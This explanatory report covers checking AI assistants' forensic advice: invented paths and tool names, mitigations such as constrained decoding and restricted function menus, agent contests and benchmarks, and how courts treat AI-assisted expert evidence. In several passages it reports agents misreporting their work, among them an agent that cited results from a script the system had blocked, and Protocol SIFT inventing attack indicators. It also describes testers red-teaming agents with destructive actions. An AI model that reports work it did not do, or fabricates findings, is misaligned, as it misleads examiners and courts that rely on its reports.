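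A ready-made test image has the opposite problem, because its software doesn't change. NIST's Data Leakage Case, which comes with an answer key, resembles this investigation because it concerns an employee who takes company files. But its events are set in 2015, so its Google Drive data comes from the older program, and testing against it would confirm the path that is wrong for this laptop.

The way someone installed a program can also change the path. Autopsy's *MCP (Claude Desktop) Integration*, a page from the manual of the forensic suite, tells users where to find `claude_desktop_config.json`, the settings file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for chatting with its models. On Windows, it is in this subfolder of the user's own folder:

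`AppData\Local\Packages\Claude_pzs8sxrjxfjjc\LocalCache\Roaming\Claude`

Many older guides give the shorter `AppData\Roaming\Claude`. Windows redirects files to the longer path when someone installs the program as a Windows app package, so two laptops with the same version of Windows can have the file in different places. The manual warns that such apps "change quickly" and advises searching the system if the file isn't there. An examiner can search the whole working copy for the file name, which takes a little longer than opening one folder but works even if every published path is out of date, as long as the name hasn't changed.

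### Commands and search patterns

A command needs the same checks, and each of its options should be checked too. Most forensic programs print a list of their options, which the examiner can compare with the assistant's command before running it. In Windows, for example, `wevtutil cl /?` explains that `cl` clears a log, so a responder who had asked how to save one would know not to use `cl`. Looking up and trying such commands is safest on another computer, because a typing mistake on the affected system could do the damage the check was meant to prevent.

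Search patterns can fail without any error message. Scanlon and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a regular expression, a search pattern for text, to find email addresses. It missed `test@example.com` because it allowed only capital letters in the last part of the address. ChatGPT also wrote a pattern for credit card numbers, but the test numbers it supplied contained spaces and didn't match. Running the patterns on a file with a few known addresses and card numbers would have revealed either mistake within seconds. Without such a test, an examiner would have seen only that a search of a laptop found no addresses or card numbers.

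### Why a second model is weak confirmation

Asking another assistant whether a tool exists is quicker than looking for it but unreliable, because different models can invent the same names, as they did in Churilov's survey.

Asking a model about a suspect tool name can make invented answers more likely, because the question puts the name into the prompt. Djire and colleagues tested small models with prompts that contained made-up package names, and the share of invented packages in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points. For the programming language Ruby, it reached between 80.9% and 95.2%, depending on the method used to prevent inventions. Large assistants may be less susceptible, but an examiner who wants a second model's opinion should ask which tool reads Prefetch files on Windows 10, without mentioning "SuperFetch Parser". A different answer may be a reason to doubt the first,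 but the examiner still has to look up the tool even if both models name the same one.

### Giving the model something to look up

Some aids are meant to keep bad references from reaching an examiner. The most common is lookup, which adds related entries from a document collection to the prompt.

Lookup had the largest average effect of the methods Djire and colleagues tried. Across eight small models and four programming languages, it cut the share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%. The rate fell by 10.7 percentage points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust, but rose by 12.7 for JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect that the JavaScript index, or the way they searched it, caused the increase. A laboratory that builds a store of forensic documents could have the same problem with one type of device and not notice unless it tests each type separately.

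In digital forensics, the evidence that lookup and further training help consists of opinions. Yin and colleagues say that ForensicLLM's design, which combines the two, reduces hallucinations. In the user study by Sharma and colleagues, most of the gain in participants' correctness ratings came with lookup, and further training added less.

### Restricting a model to registered names

*PackMonitor* makes it impossible for a model to write an unregistered package name after `pip install`, the command that installs Python packages. It turns a list of 706,618 names from the PyPI registry into a map of which characters can follow each beginning of a name. While the model writes ordinary text, the program only monitors the output. When an installation command begins, the program checks every possible next token against the map and sets a token's probability to zero if no registered name could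 continue with it. The model can end the name only when it is a complete registered name.

The table shows the share of recommended packages that were invented, for five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In self-checking, the model reviews its own answer and may rewrite it.

| Model | No aid | Lookup | Self-checking | Lookup and self-checking | *PackMonitor* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
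| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% | 0% |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the method, as long as the list is right. The method added only 0.06 to 0.58 seconds per answer. Further training on correct examples had worse side effects. In a separate test, it lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the model then solved only 45.7% of programming tasks, compared with 72.6% before. With *PackMonitor*, the score on those tasks didn't change, as expected, because the restriction acts only on installation commands and the tasks ask for working functions.

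The experiments didn't measure whether the names that replaced the invented ones were useful. *PackMonitor* gives the example of a model about to write `google-protobuf`, which doesn't exist, instead of `protobuf`. If the list contained only `protobuf` and `google-auth`, then once the model had written `google-`, the program would let it continue only with `auth`. The user would then install a real package for logging in to Google services, a mistake that is harder to notice than an invented name. The full list offers more ways to continue, but the program still can't go back and restart the name. It would also accept a malicious package if an attacker had already registered the invented name.

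Restricting a model's output to a list of valid names could work in forensics where the list is complete. Volatility can list its own plugins, so a model restricted to that list could never recommend a plugin that doesn't exist. The method would be a poor choice for file paths, because the model couldn't give a correct path that was missing from the list. An examiner also can't add the restriction to a commercial chat service, because it requires control over each token as the model writes.

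### Agents that can use only listed functions

An agent can avoid writing commands altogether if a programmer gives it a menu of functions. Many projects do this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to other programs. Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues (2025), in *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics*, explain how much depends on the design of the menu. Their example is a request to list the deleted files in a disk image with The Sleuth Kit, a set of free forensic programs:

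- With `run_tsk_command()`, the model can run any command in the kit. It has to know that the right program is `fls`, choose the options and interpret the output.
- With `get_fls_output()`, it no longer has to write the command, but it must still know what `fls` does and that an asterisk marks a deleted file.
- With `list_deleted_files_using_fls()`, it only has to pick the function. Ordinary code does the rest.

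The last design relies on a programmer's knowledge instead of the model's, and the programmer can also get it wrong. If the function contains an outdated path, it will fail on every laptop with the newer version. Because this error is systematic, like any other tool's, a laboratory can find it with a test image and correct it once. Function names also need care because, as Hilgert and colleagues point out, `extract_deleted_files()` could refer to carving, the recycle bin or the file system's records. They also want every function to be read-only and to log each call with its inputs, output and time. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not test any of this.

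Autopsy 4.23.0 offers such an interface, which lets a connected model read the open case but not change it. The manual warns that a model connected to both Autopsy and the related program Cyber Triage may switch between their data unless each prompt says which to use. Even with read-only access, an agent could therefore answer a question about one suspect with data about another.

Protocol SIFT, the starting point for the 2026 SANS contest, relies more on the model. It connects Claude to more than 200 forensic tools, and Lee describes how it turns a plain request into an exact command for MFTECmd, which reads the master table of an NTFS disk. In *find-evil*, the contestant vinayvobbili reports that Protocol SIFT invented indicators of an attack because it skimmed tool outputs of 50,000 lines. He had an ordinary program extract the indicators and made the agent compare its findings with them.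 He reports that on one image the agent then corrected its conclusion that the computer had not contacted an attacker's server. This is one entrant's account of his own work, but the remedy is sensible because an ordinary program can process every line of the output.

The contest winner, Mulder, has more than 140 functions and no access to a command line. Each finding must cite the log entry of a tool run, and the program rejects any finding whose entry doesn't exist. This stops an agent from citing a run that never happened, which the OpenClaw agent in effect did when it reported results from a script that the computer had blocked.

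Mulder's maker tested it on NIST's Data Leakage Case, using 20 items from the answer key. The table gives the median of three runs.

| Model | Exact fact stated | At least related evidence found | Claims that the key contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

With the best model, the agent found something relevant to nearly every item, but it gave the exact serial number, file name, time or count for fewer than half. It also made false claims while citing real tool runs. The interface checks that the cited run took place, but not that its output supports the finding. The answer key has been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training, which would make these scores too high.

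SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) goes too far in describing fabrication as "effectively ruled out". Almost all of the 123 entries that reached judging blocked attempts to alter the evidence, which is a real achievement, but protecting evidence doesn't ensure that an agent interprets it correctly. The fifth-placed agent refused all 14 destructive actions that testers tried, and the hash of the evidence didn't change. However, it had also confirmed a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, and withdrew the claim only after rerunning its tools.

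*SIR-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in cloud incident response. Its agent used every expected tool in every type of attack, so the researchers made that score optional and gave more weight to whether the agent drew useful findings from the output. Choosing a tool may no longer be the main difficulty for strong models given a fixed list of tools, but an examiner who asks a chat assistant an open question doesn't have such a list.

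None of these projects reports testing the same model on the same evidence with and without the restricted interface, so the size of the interface's effect on errors is unknown.

### Tying each finding to its source

Checking a finding is much faster if the examiner can go straight to the data behind it. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* describes an identifier for this purpose. A program joins the device's ID, the database's path and its file name, computes the SHA-256 hash of the result and keeps the first eight characters. It then adds the table and the row. Row 42 of the table `messages` in a WhatsApp database becomes:

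`788492af_messages_42`

Every item the model extracts keeps this identifier. Its eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so the chance that any two of the 2,864 databases in the study share an identifier is roughly 0.1%. A laboratory with millions of databases would need a longer identifier.

The identifier shows where a row came from but not whether its contents are intact, because the hash doesn't cover the data in the row. The study reports 100% "chain-of-custody adherence", but this means only that every item kept its identifier and other metadata.

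The researchers also drew 72 links between items, such as an email address and the app that used it, and 68 were correct. The other four attached a time or an email address to the wrong app. The researchers found these mistakes by comparing the links with the published solutions to the contest that had supplied the phone image. A real case has no published solutions, so someone has to open the rows to check the links.

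One example shows why that is worth doing. The paper prints a value from a Snapchat database that contains `heisenbergercarro@gmail.com`. The model's cleaned-up version is two letters shorter, `heisenbergcarro@gmail.com`, and has a confidence score of 10 out of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, which spells the address both ways elsewhere. If the model did change it, an investigator could have requested records for someone else's account. The identifier makes it easy to compare the two versions, but the high confidence score would discourage investigators from doing so.

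Yun and colleagues also ran their test with the table that links labels to records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then named the right source in 24 of the 28 cases that no model could properly answer without the table, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 21.

The table also made agreement between the models better evidence that an answer was supported. Without it, both gave the same correct answer in 11 cases where nothing they had been shown supported it. The table eliminated these cases. Even so, each model answered only 49 of the 64 questions about sources correctly with the table and the original labels. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 right, so it makes little sense to use a language model to check such links.

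### People who check the output

All these aids leave some errors for a person to catch. In the SANS contest, 90 incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations. They ran the agents and attacked their safeguards. In the last round, they tested the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw data. SANS presents this as a test of whether a responder would act on an agent's report at two in the morning.

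The competition measured the agents far better than it measured the people. The published results don't include how many false findings the judges overlooked, and the judges were looking for weaknesses, which a tired responder who wants an answer may not do. One judge took under a minute to reproduce a finalist's claim to have no contradictions, but rerunning a program shows only that it gives the same answer again, and that answer could still be wrong.

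The ForensicLLM user study comes closer to everyday behaviour. Many participants apparently didn't look up citations, even though they had no live attack to deal with. Someone in a hurry probably wouldn't check more.

To measure how time pressure affects review, researchers could give examiners a set of AI findings with planted errors, such as a path from the wrong Windows version, and give only some of the examiners a time limit. Comparing the share of errors each group catches would show the effect of the deadline. The test should also include correct findings, because otherwise an examiner could get a perfect score just by rejecting everything.

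Until a laboratory has such figures for its own staff, building the check into the procedure is safer than relying on vigilance. For example, a report template could block the sentence "no trace found" until the examiner has entered the path, the program version and the test that confirmed them.

### When checking is worth the time

The time that AI saves is uncertain. Lee's prototype analysed a compromised computer on stage in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. The same work usually takes responders a week or longer by hand, according to the SANS Institute announcement, but according to the SANS results page it takes an analyst a day. Neither figure comes from a timed comparison or includes the time to check the agent's findings.

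The median respondent to Hargreaves and colleagues' survey spent five hours on research per case. If that covers 12 references, each takes 25 minutes. As a rough guess, asking a chat assistant takes one minute, the first three steps of the check take five minutes, and a full test on a spare computer takes 45.

| Full tests in the case | Time with the assistant | Saved out of five hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
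| None | 1 hour 12 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| Two | 2 hours 42 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Five | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Twelve | 10 hours 12 minutes | None, and over five hours lost |

The comparison is a little unfair to the assistant, because paths from blogs can also be wrong, and a careful examiner would test some of those too. But it shows that nobody can fully test every reference and still save time, so the examiner has to choose which ones to test that way.

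Positive findings usually need the least checking, and searches that find nothing need more. In the earlier example of a trace that was 90% likely, a 4% chance of a wrong path left a 26% chance that the trace existed despite an empty result. If the first three steps caught four out of five wrong paths, the chance of a wrong path would fall to 0.8% and the 26% would fall to about 7%. Those steps take only five minutes, but 7% is still too high if the examiner is going to report that the employee lied, so the full 45-minute test is then worth doing.

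Examiners need to test a command before running it on a live computer, even when they are in a hurry, because checking it afterward can't recover a lost log. Laboratories can do much of this testing before an incident and keep a list of the commands they have tried.

Checking also takes less work when laboratories share their tests. Once someone has confirmed where a given version of Google Drive keeps its data, other examiners can use the result until the program changes, as long as the record includes the version, the steps and what the test found.

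## How courts treat expert work that relied on an AI assistant

An examiner may have to present the findings in court as an expert witness. In US federal courts, a judge first decides whether the jury may hear them, mainly under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. *2023 Amendments to Federal Rules of Evidence with Committee Notes* gives their current wording. The table applies the conditions to the examiner who took an AnyDesk path from an assistant, searched only that folder and reported no incoming connection.

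| Rule 702 condition | The AnyDesk search |
| --- | --- |
| The expert's specialised knowledge will help the court | Met, since few jurors know where AnyDesk keeps its log |
| Sufficient facts or data | Doubtful, since the examiner looked in one of two possible folders |
| Reliable principles and methods | Met for searching a verified copy, doubtful for using a path that nobody checked |
| Reliable application of the methods to the case | Not met if someone ran AnyDesk without installing it |

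An examiner who had tested AnyDesk both ways and searched both folders would probably meet all four conditions, even though the first path came from an AI assistant.

### What "known error rate" asks for

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess the reliability of an expert's scientific method by considering whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its "known or potential rate of error" is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court extended this approach to technical experts and let judges choose the factors that suit the case.

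The Court set no maximum error rate, and a judge can admit a method that has no published rate. Any estimate should cover the examiner's whole procedure. For the AnyDesk search, the rate would be how often the procedure misses a connection that took place. The assistant's error rate matters much less once the examiner has confirmed both locations on a test computer. The main remaining risk is then that someone deleted the log.

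No error rate has been published for the assistant's forensic paths, and quoting Churilov's rates for software packages in court instead would be misleading. An expert asked for a rate would do better to present an error mitigation analysis that explains how the search could have failed and which test ruled that out.

### What experts owe the court in England and Wales

In England and Wales, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the side that pays. In criminal cases, Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires the report to detail any literature or other information the expert relied on. The report must also name whoever carried out each examination or test, and include the information the court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. The side calling the expert must disclose anything it knows that could undermine the opinion's reliability.

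The practice directions that accompany these rules contain the nearest equivalent to Daubert's error rate. When an opinion relies on a test or measurement, judges can consider whether the expert has properly accounted for its margin of uncertainty.

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules similarly requires civil experts to list the material they relied on. They also sign a statement of truth, and they risk proceedings for contempt of court if they make a false statement in the report without an honest belief in its truth. An examiner who trusted an invented file path would usually have believed it was real, so contempt is an unlikely penalty for carelessness alone.

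An AI assistant's answer about where AnyDesk keeps its log seems to count as information the expert relied on, unless the expert confirmed the path independently.

### Invented citations in expert reports

Kohls v. Ellison concerned a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), the declaration cited two articles that didn't exist and misattributed a third.

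Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains how this happened. Hancock used GPT-4o to help with a first draft and put "cite" in brackets where he meant to add references later, including one to an article he had written himself. GPT-4o filled in the placeholders with invented references, and he didn't notice.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025. She criticized lawyers and experts who "abdicate their independent judgment and critical thinking skills". Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that she did not fault Hancock for using AI in research. The attorney general offered a corrected version, and the judge accepted that Hancock was qualified. But she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court", according to Government Technology.

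Hancock knew and agreed with the three points he was making, so the false references don't show that his opinions were wrong. The ruling is still understandable, because a judge can't test most of what an expert says, and false statements among the few she can check are a good reason to doubt the rest. An examiner who ran PECmd and read its output correctly could lose a court's trust the same way by writing that he used "SuperFetch Parser".

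The consequences for the witness were milder in Concord Music v. Anthropic, a copyright case involving what Greenberg Traurig describes as a similar mishap. The witness, a data scientist at Anthropic, had cited a real article, but Claude gave it the wrong title and authors when formatting the reference. In May 2025 the judge struck the affected passage and left the rest of the declaration in place.

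The consequences were worst in LeDoux v. Outliers, a case in the federal court in Tacoma, Washington. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* describes three rulings from 2026:

- On 9 January, the court excluded several experts on other procedural grounds and noted invented citations in at least one of their reports.
- On 24 July, it sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings.
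- On 18 August, it excluded another expert's report under Rule 702, because the invented citations made his opinions inherently unreliable. Without him, the plaintiff had too little evidence to continue, and the court dismissed the claims permanently.

The lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports. She said the citations came from two AI tools that she didn't understand how to use. The experts apparently never checked the citations. An examiner who has never used a chat assistant could therefore sign a report with invented references in it. Greenberg Traurig and NWSidebar both suggest that lawyers ask their experts about AI use. After LeDoux, it seems just as sensible for experts to ask the lawyers.

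### The calculation in Matter of Weber

In *Matter of Weber*, the New York judge Schopf (2024) considered an expert's calculations. A beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee had kept a property and used it for personal travel. His expert, Charles Ranson, argued that the trustee should have sold it earlier and reinvested the money. eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024) reports that Ranson had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations but could not recall his prompt. Expert Witness Profiler's *Trust and Estate Expert Witness' Copilot-Generated Damage Estimate Rejected* notes that he also named no publication or other source to confirm that the method was generally accepted.

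Schopf tried a similar calculation in Copilot on three court computers. The answers ranged from about $948,000 to $951,000, a 0.3% spread that would rarely matter in a damages claim. The more serious problem was that nobody could reconstruct what Ranson had asked Copilot to calculate. The judge also found his evidence speculative and thought he lacked expertise in real estate.

Schopf went further and said that evidence created with AI requires disclosure and a Frye hearing, according to Mealey's *AI Evidence Requires Frye Hearing, New York Surrogate Court Judge Says* (2024). New York still uses the Frye standard, which predates Daubert and requires that the relevant field generally accept the principle or procedure behind the testimony. Hodgson Russ' *Baby Did a Bad Bad Thing So She Can't Be Executor* discusses how the standard applied in Weber. The ruling comes from a county trial court,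 so other courts don't have to follow it.

*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the case needed no special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to disclose it so that the other side can check the numbers, and an expert who asks a chatbot has to disclose the queries for the same reason. Disclosure suits forensic leads better than a Frye hearing, which would test whether examiners in general accept chat assistants. That matters little if this examiner tested the path, and if nobody did, the ordinary duty to explain the method would expose the gap. However, unlike a spreadsheet calculation, a chatbot query may give a different answer when someone repeats it.

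### A precedent from a web search

In November 2026, two senior High Court judges in England criticised a Crown prosecutor who had cited a case that didn't exist. They called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

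Examiners can make the same mistake without opening a chat assistant. An examiner who searches the web for "AnyDesk log location" may get an AI-written answer above the links and copy the path from it. If a lawyer later asks whether the examiner used AI, the examiner may honestly say no.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of such incidents in the UK, which includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones. The prosecutor's case was its 101st entry. Lee thinks many cases are missing because lower courts often don't publish their decisions. Worldwide, the researcher Damien Charlotin found fewer cases with invented citations in 2026 than in 2025, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

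The federal appeals court in Denver announced the rule in Henderson's title on 20 November 2026. From the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. If they don't, the court can strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine. Checking citations would expose an invented precedent, but the rule doesn't require anyone to verify a file path in the evidence.

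### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that no expert presents. For example, the company's IT manager could run a forensic agent on the laptop and give the court a printout of its conclusion that nobody had connected remotely. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 for such evidence. Under the original draft, "machine-generated evidence" had to meet Rule 702's conditions if it would have counted as expert testimony from a person.

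As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (*Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). On 7 May 2026 it revised the text but decided against another round of public comment for the time being, according to its chair (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). In June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

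Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The rule may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The revised text applies only to artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the test conditions were similar enough to the case. A forensic agent tested only on Windows 10 disks would have trouble meeting that standard in a case about a phone.

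Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

A few opponents thought it was too early for a rule, and most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warned that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A related worry was that the rule would help parties avoid using a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is only partly convincing, because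 more parties might try this once a rule described how. The revised text normally requires an expert, which deals with the worry more directly.

Another dispute is whether to borrow Rule 702's conditions at all. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that the committee should write standards for machines instead of making readers translate rules meant for human witnesses. Furman notes the drawback that AI evidence would then face different rules depending on whether an expert testified.

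Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would use the hearsay rule instead (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, and he would extend this to what an AI told them, with exceptions for evidence that deserves admission. The committee considers the existing hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin and the committee agree that the existing rules already cover experts who rely on AI, so what happens to Rule 707 hardly affects an examiner who testifies in person.

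The committee's separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), could affect examiners more. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would have to produce some evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter has proposed a list of facts that could support such a claim, including anomalous metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and known use of generative AI by the party offering the item. If an employee used an AI assistant to make a genuine customer list and the file had a false creation date, that date could be enough to start a dispute about whether someone had fabricated the list. The committee has not approved this draft.

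### Drafts, leads and findings

Which rules apply depends on what the assistant did.

| Use of AI | Example | US federal courts | England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | An assistant writes the background section and adds references | Rule 702, and in civil cases the filing lawyer's duty under Rule 11 | The expert's duty to the court and the statement of truth |
| Finding leads | An assistant says where AnyDesk keeps its log, and the examiner opens it | Rule 702 if the finding depends on the lead | The duty to list information relied on, at least arguably |
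| Producing the finding, with an expert | An agent reads the log and concludes that nobody connected, and an examiner presents this | Rule 702 | The duty to say who carried out the examination and to show that the opinion is reliable |
| Producing the finding, without an expert | An IT manager hands over the agent's printout | No rule clearly applies, though Rule 707 would | Experts' duties apply only to someone giving expert evidence |

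The expert in Kohls v. Ellison used AI to help with a draft, while the expert in Weber used it to check a calculation, which is closer to producing the finding. None of the rulings described here concerned an investigative lead.

In US civil cases, an examiner may have to disclose an AI assistant's answer even if it was used only as a lead. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires most expert reports to include the facts or data the expert considered. Under the official note to the rule's 2010 amendment, this is interpreted broadly and includes material from any source that contains "factual ingredients". An assistant's answer about a file location seems to qualify. But the same rule protects drafts of the report from disclosure. Asking for a file path and polishing the report in the same conversation could lead to a dispute over which parts the other side may see, so it's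 safer to use separate conversations.

### Why a wrong path is harder to expose than a false citation

A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up in a legal database within minutes, but exposing a wrong file path requires a copy of the disk and someone who knows where that version of the program keeps its log. Many defendants can't afford a second examiner, and if a case settles or ends in a guilty plea, a second examiner may never check the work.

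The other side also has less reason to look for a missed trace, because finding one may not help its case the way exposing a false citation almost always does. If a wrong file path leads the company's examiner to overlook the USB stick, the employee's lawyers have no reason to pay for a search that might find it.

Even when a second examiner finds the trace, the first examiner's error may look like an ordinary oversight. Nobody will know that an assistant supplied the path unless the first examiner kept the conversation or admits it under questioning. The counts by Lee and Charlotin would also leave out the error, because they cover false citations and similar mistakes in court documents. A lack of reported cases would therefore be poor evidence that wrong paths are rare.

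To uncover such an error, a lawyer should ask where the examiner got each path and how they confirmed it. Those questions work even if the examiner doesn't realise the path came from an AI.

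## Whether the same checks work in other sensitive technical work

An examiner with a working copy can look up a path, try it, and start again if it was wrong. Other people who follow an assistant's technical advice may have no copy and no second attempt. How well the forensic checks work for them depends on four conditions:

1. Someone keeps an authoritative list of the real names or locations.
2. A lookup takes little time compared with the harm a mistake could do.
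3. People can try the step first in a place where it does no damage.
4. A wrong reference fails visibly.

A job doesn't have to meet all four conditions. If a wrong step is harmless and produces an error message, people can try it and don't need a list. If a wrong step fails silently, they have to look it up or test it on known data. The worst case is a step that nobody can try beforehand and that seems to succeed when it is wrong. Legal citations are easier to check than file paths, because databases list the judgments and reading one changes nothing.

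| Step | Authoritative list | Cheap lookup | Safe trial | Visible failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a path in a working copy | Partial | Yes, if someone has listed the path | Yes | Often not |
| Running a command on an attacked computer | Yes for the command, often not for the organisation's own systems | Minutes, which may be too long | Only on another computer | Often not |
| Installing a software package | Yes for most languages | Seconds | Yes, on a disposable machine | Yes, unless someone has registered the invented name |
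| Deleting cloud storage | Yes, in the owner's account | Seconds | Rarely | Only once the data is gone |

### Responding to an attack on running computers

Incident responders use the same artefacts as forensic examiners, so the same lists cover many of their references. They also need facts that no public list contains, such as which server runs payroll or which accounts the administrators use at night.

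*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) presents a small model that suggests how to respond to an attack. The paper describes hallucinated actions as ones that look plausible but are incorrect or unrelated to the incident. For example, an assistant might recommend blocking an address that belongs to the company's own backup server. The command and the address would both be real, and only someone who knew the network would see the problem.

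Kim Hammar, one of the researchers, gave a similar reason for keeping people involved. In Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, he says fully autonomous response is unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ between organisations. These differences may become less of an obstacle for agents, which could collect some of this information by inspecting the network, but a chat assistant has only what the responder types in.

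Time pressure is greatest at the start of an incident, when the attacker may be moving to another computer while the responder looks up a command option. The 2025 paper cites an average of 73 days for organisations to respond and recover, which leaves enough time for a 45-minute test at some stage. Responders can try a command on a spare machine with the same version of Windows, but that machine won't have the attacker's software. If they capture the affected computer's memory first, they can go back to that copy, although the running computer continues to change.

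Many of responders' questions aren't about commands. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) followed 45 analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Over ten months the analysts sent a language model 3,090 queries, about seven per person per month, mostly to make sense of what they were seeing and to get context. A wrong answer to such a question may not contain an invented name that an analyst could look up.

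Google has studied the use of language models in its own incident response (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025). Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) summarise that study and another in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. They say the two studies found benefits for assisting analysts, but limitations that depended on the model and the stage of the response.

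### How well models investigate attacks

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as agents on 25 staged incidents with 229 questions. The agents received captured network traffic, memory images, malicious files or logs, and they could run tools such as tshark and Volatility or install others. The incidents came from training websites that publish solutions, so the researchers reworded the descriptions and renamed files to make memorised answers less useful. They also removed assumptions from the questions, for example by asking whether there was any evidence of a port scan rather than which address it came from.

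An agent could fail a question by giving a wrong answer, giving up, or using all its turns. The table shows five of the models, with each kind of failure as a share of all questions. (The percentages don't always add up to 100, because the researchers averaged the correct answers by incident.)

| Model | Incidents fully solved | Average correct | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
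| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 of 25 | 81.7% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 25 | 80.7% | 14.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 of 25 | 71.0% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 25 | 57.9% | 19.2% | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 25 | 7.0% | 23.1% | 8.3% | 62.9% |

A responder can see when a model gives up or runs out of turns, but a wrong answer looks like any other finding. GPT-5 failed less than half as often as GPT-4o, but about 77% of its failures were wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models show no such shift toward wrong answers, so it isn't a general rule for newer models. Still, most failures of the two best models were wrong answers.

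The researchers define hallucination as making up answers or simulations without evidence. It was one of the three main causes of failure for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models. They don't publish a count for any model, and hallucination could also have caused failures in models where it wasn't in the top three. They had also removed questions that required outside knowledge, such as CVE numbers, so the test provides little evidence about references that a model has to recall.

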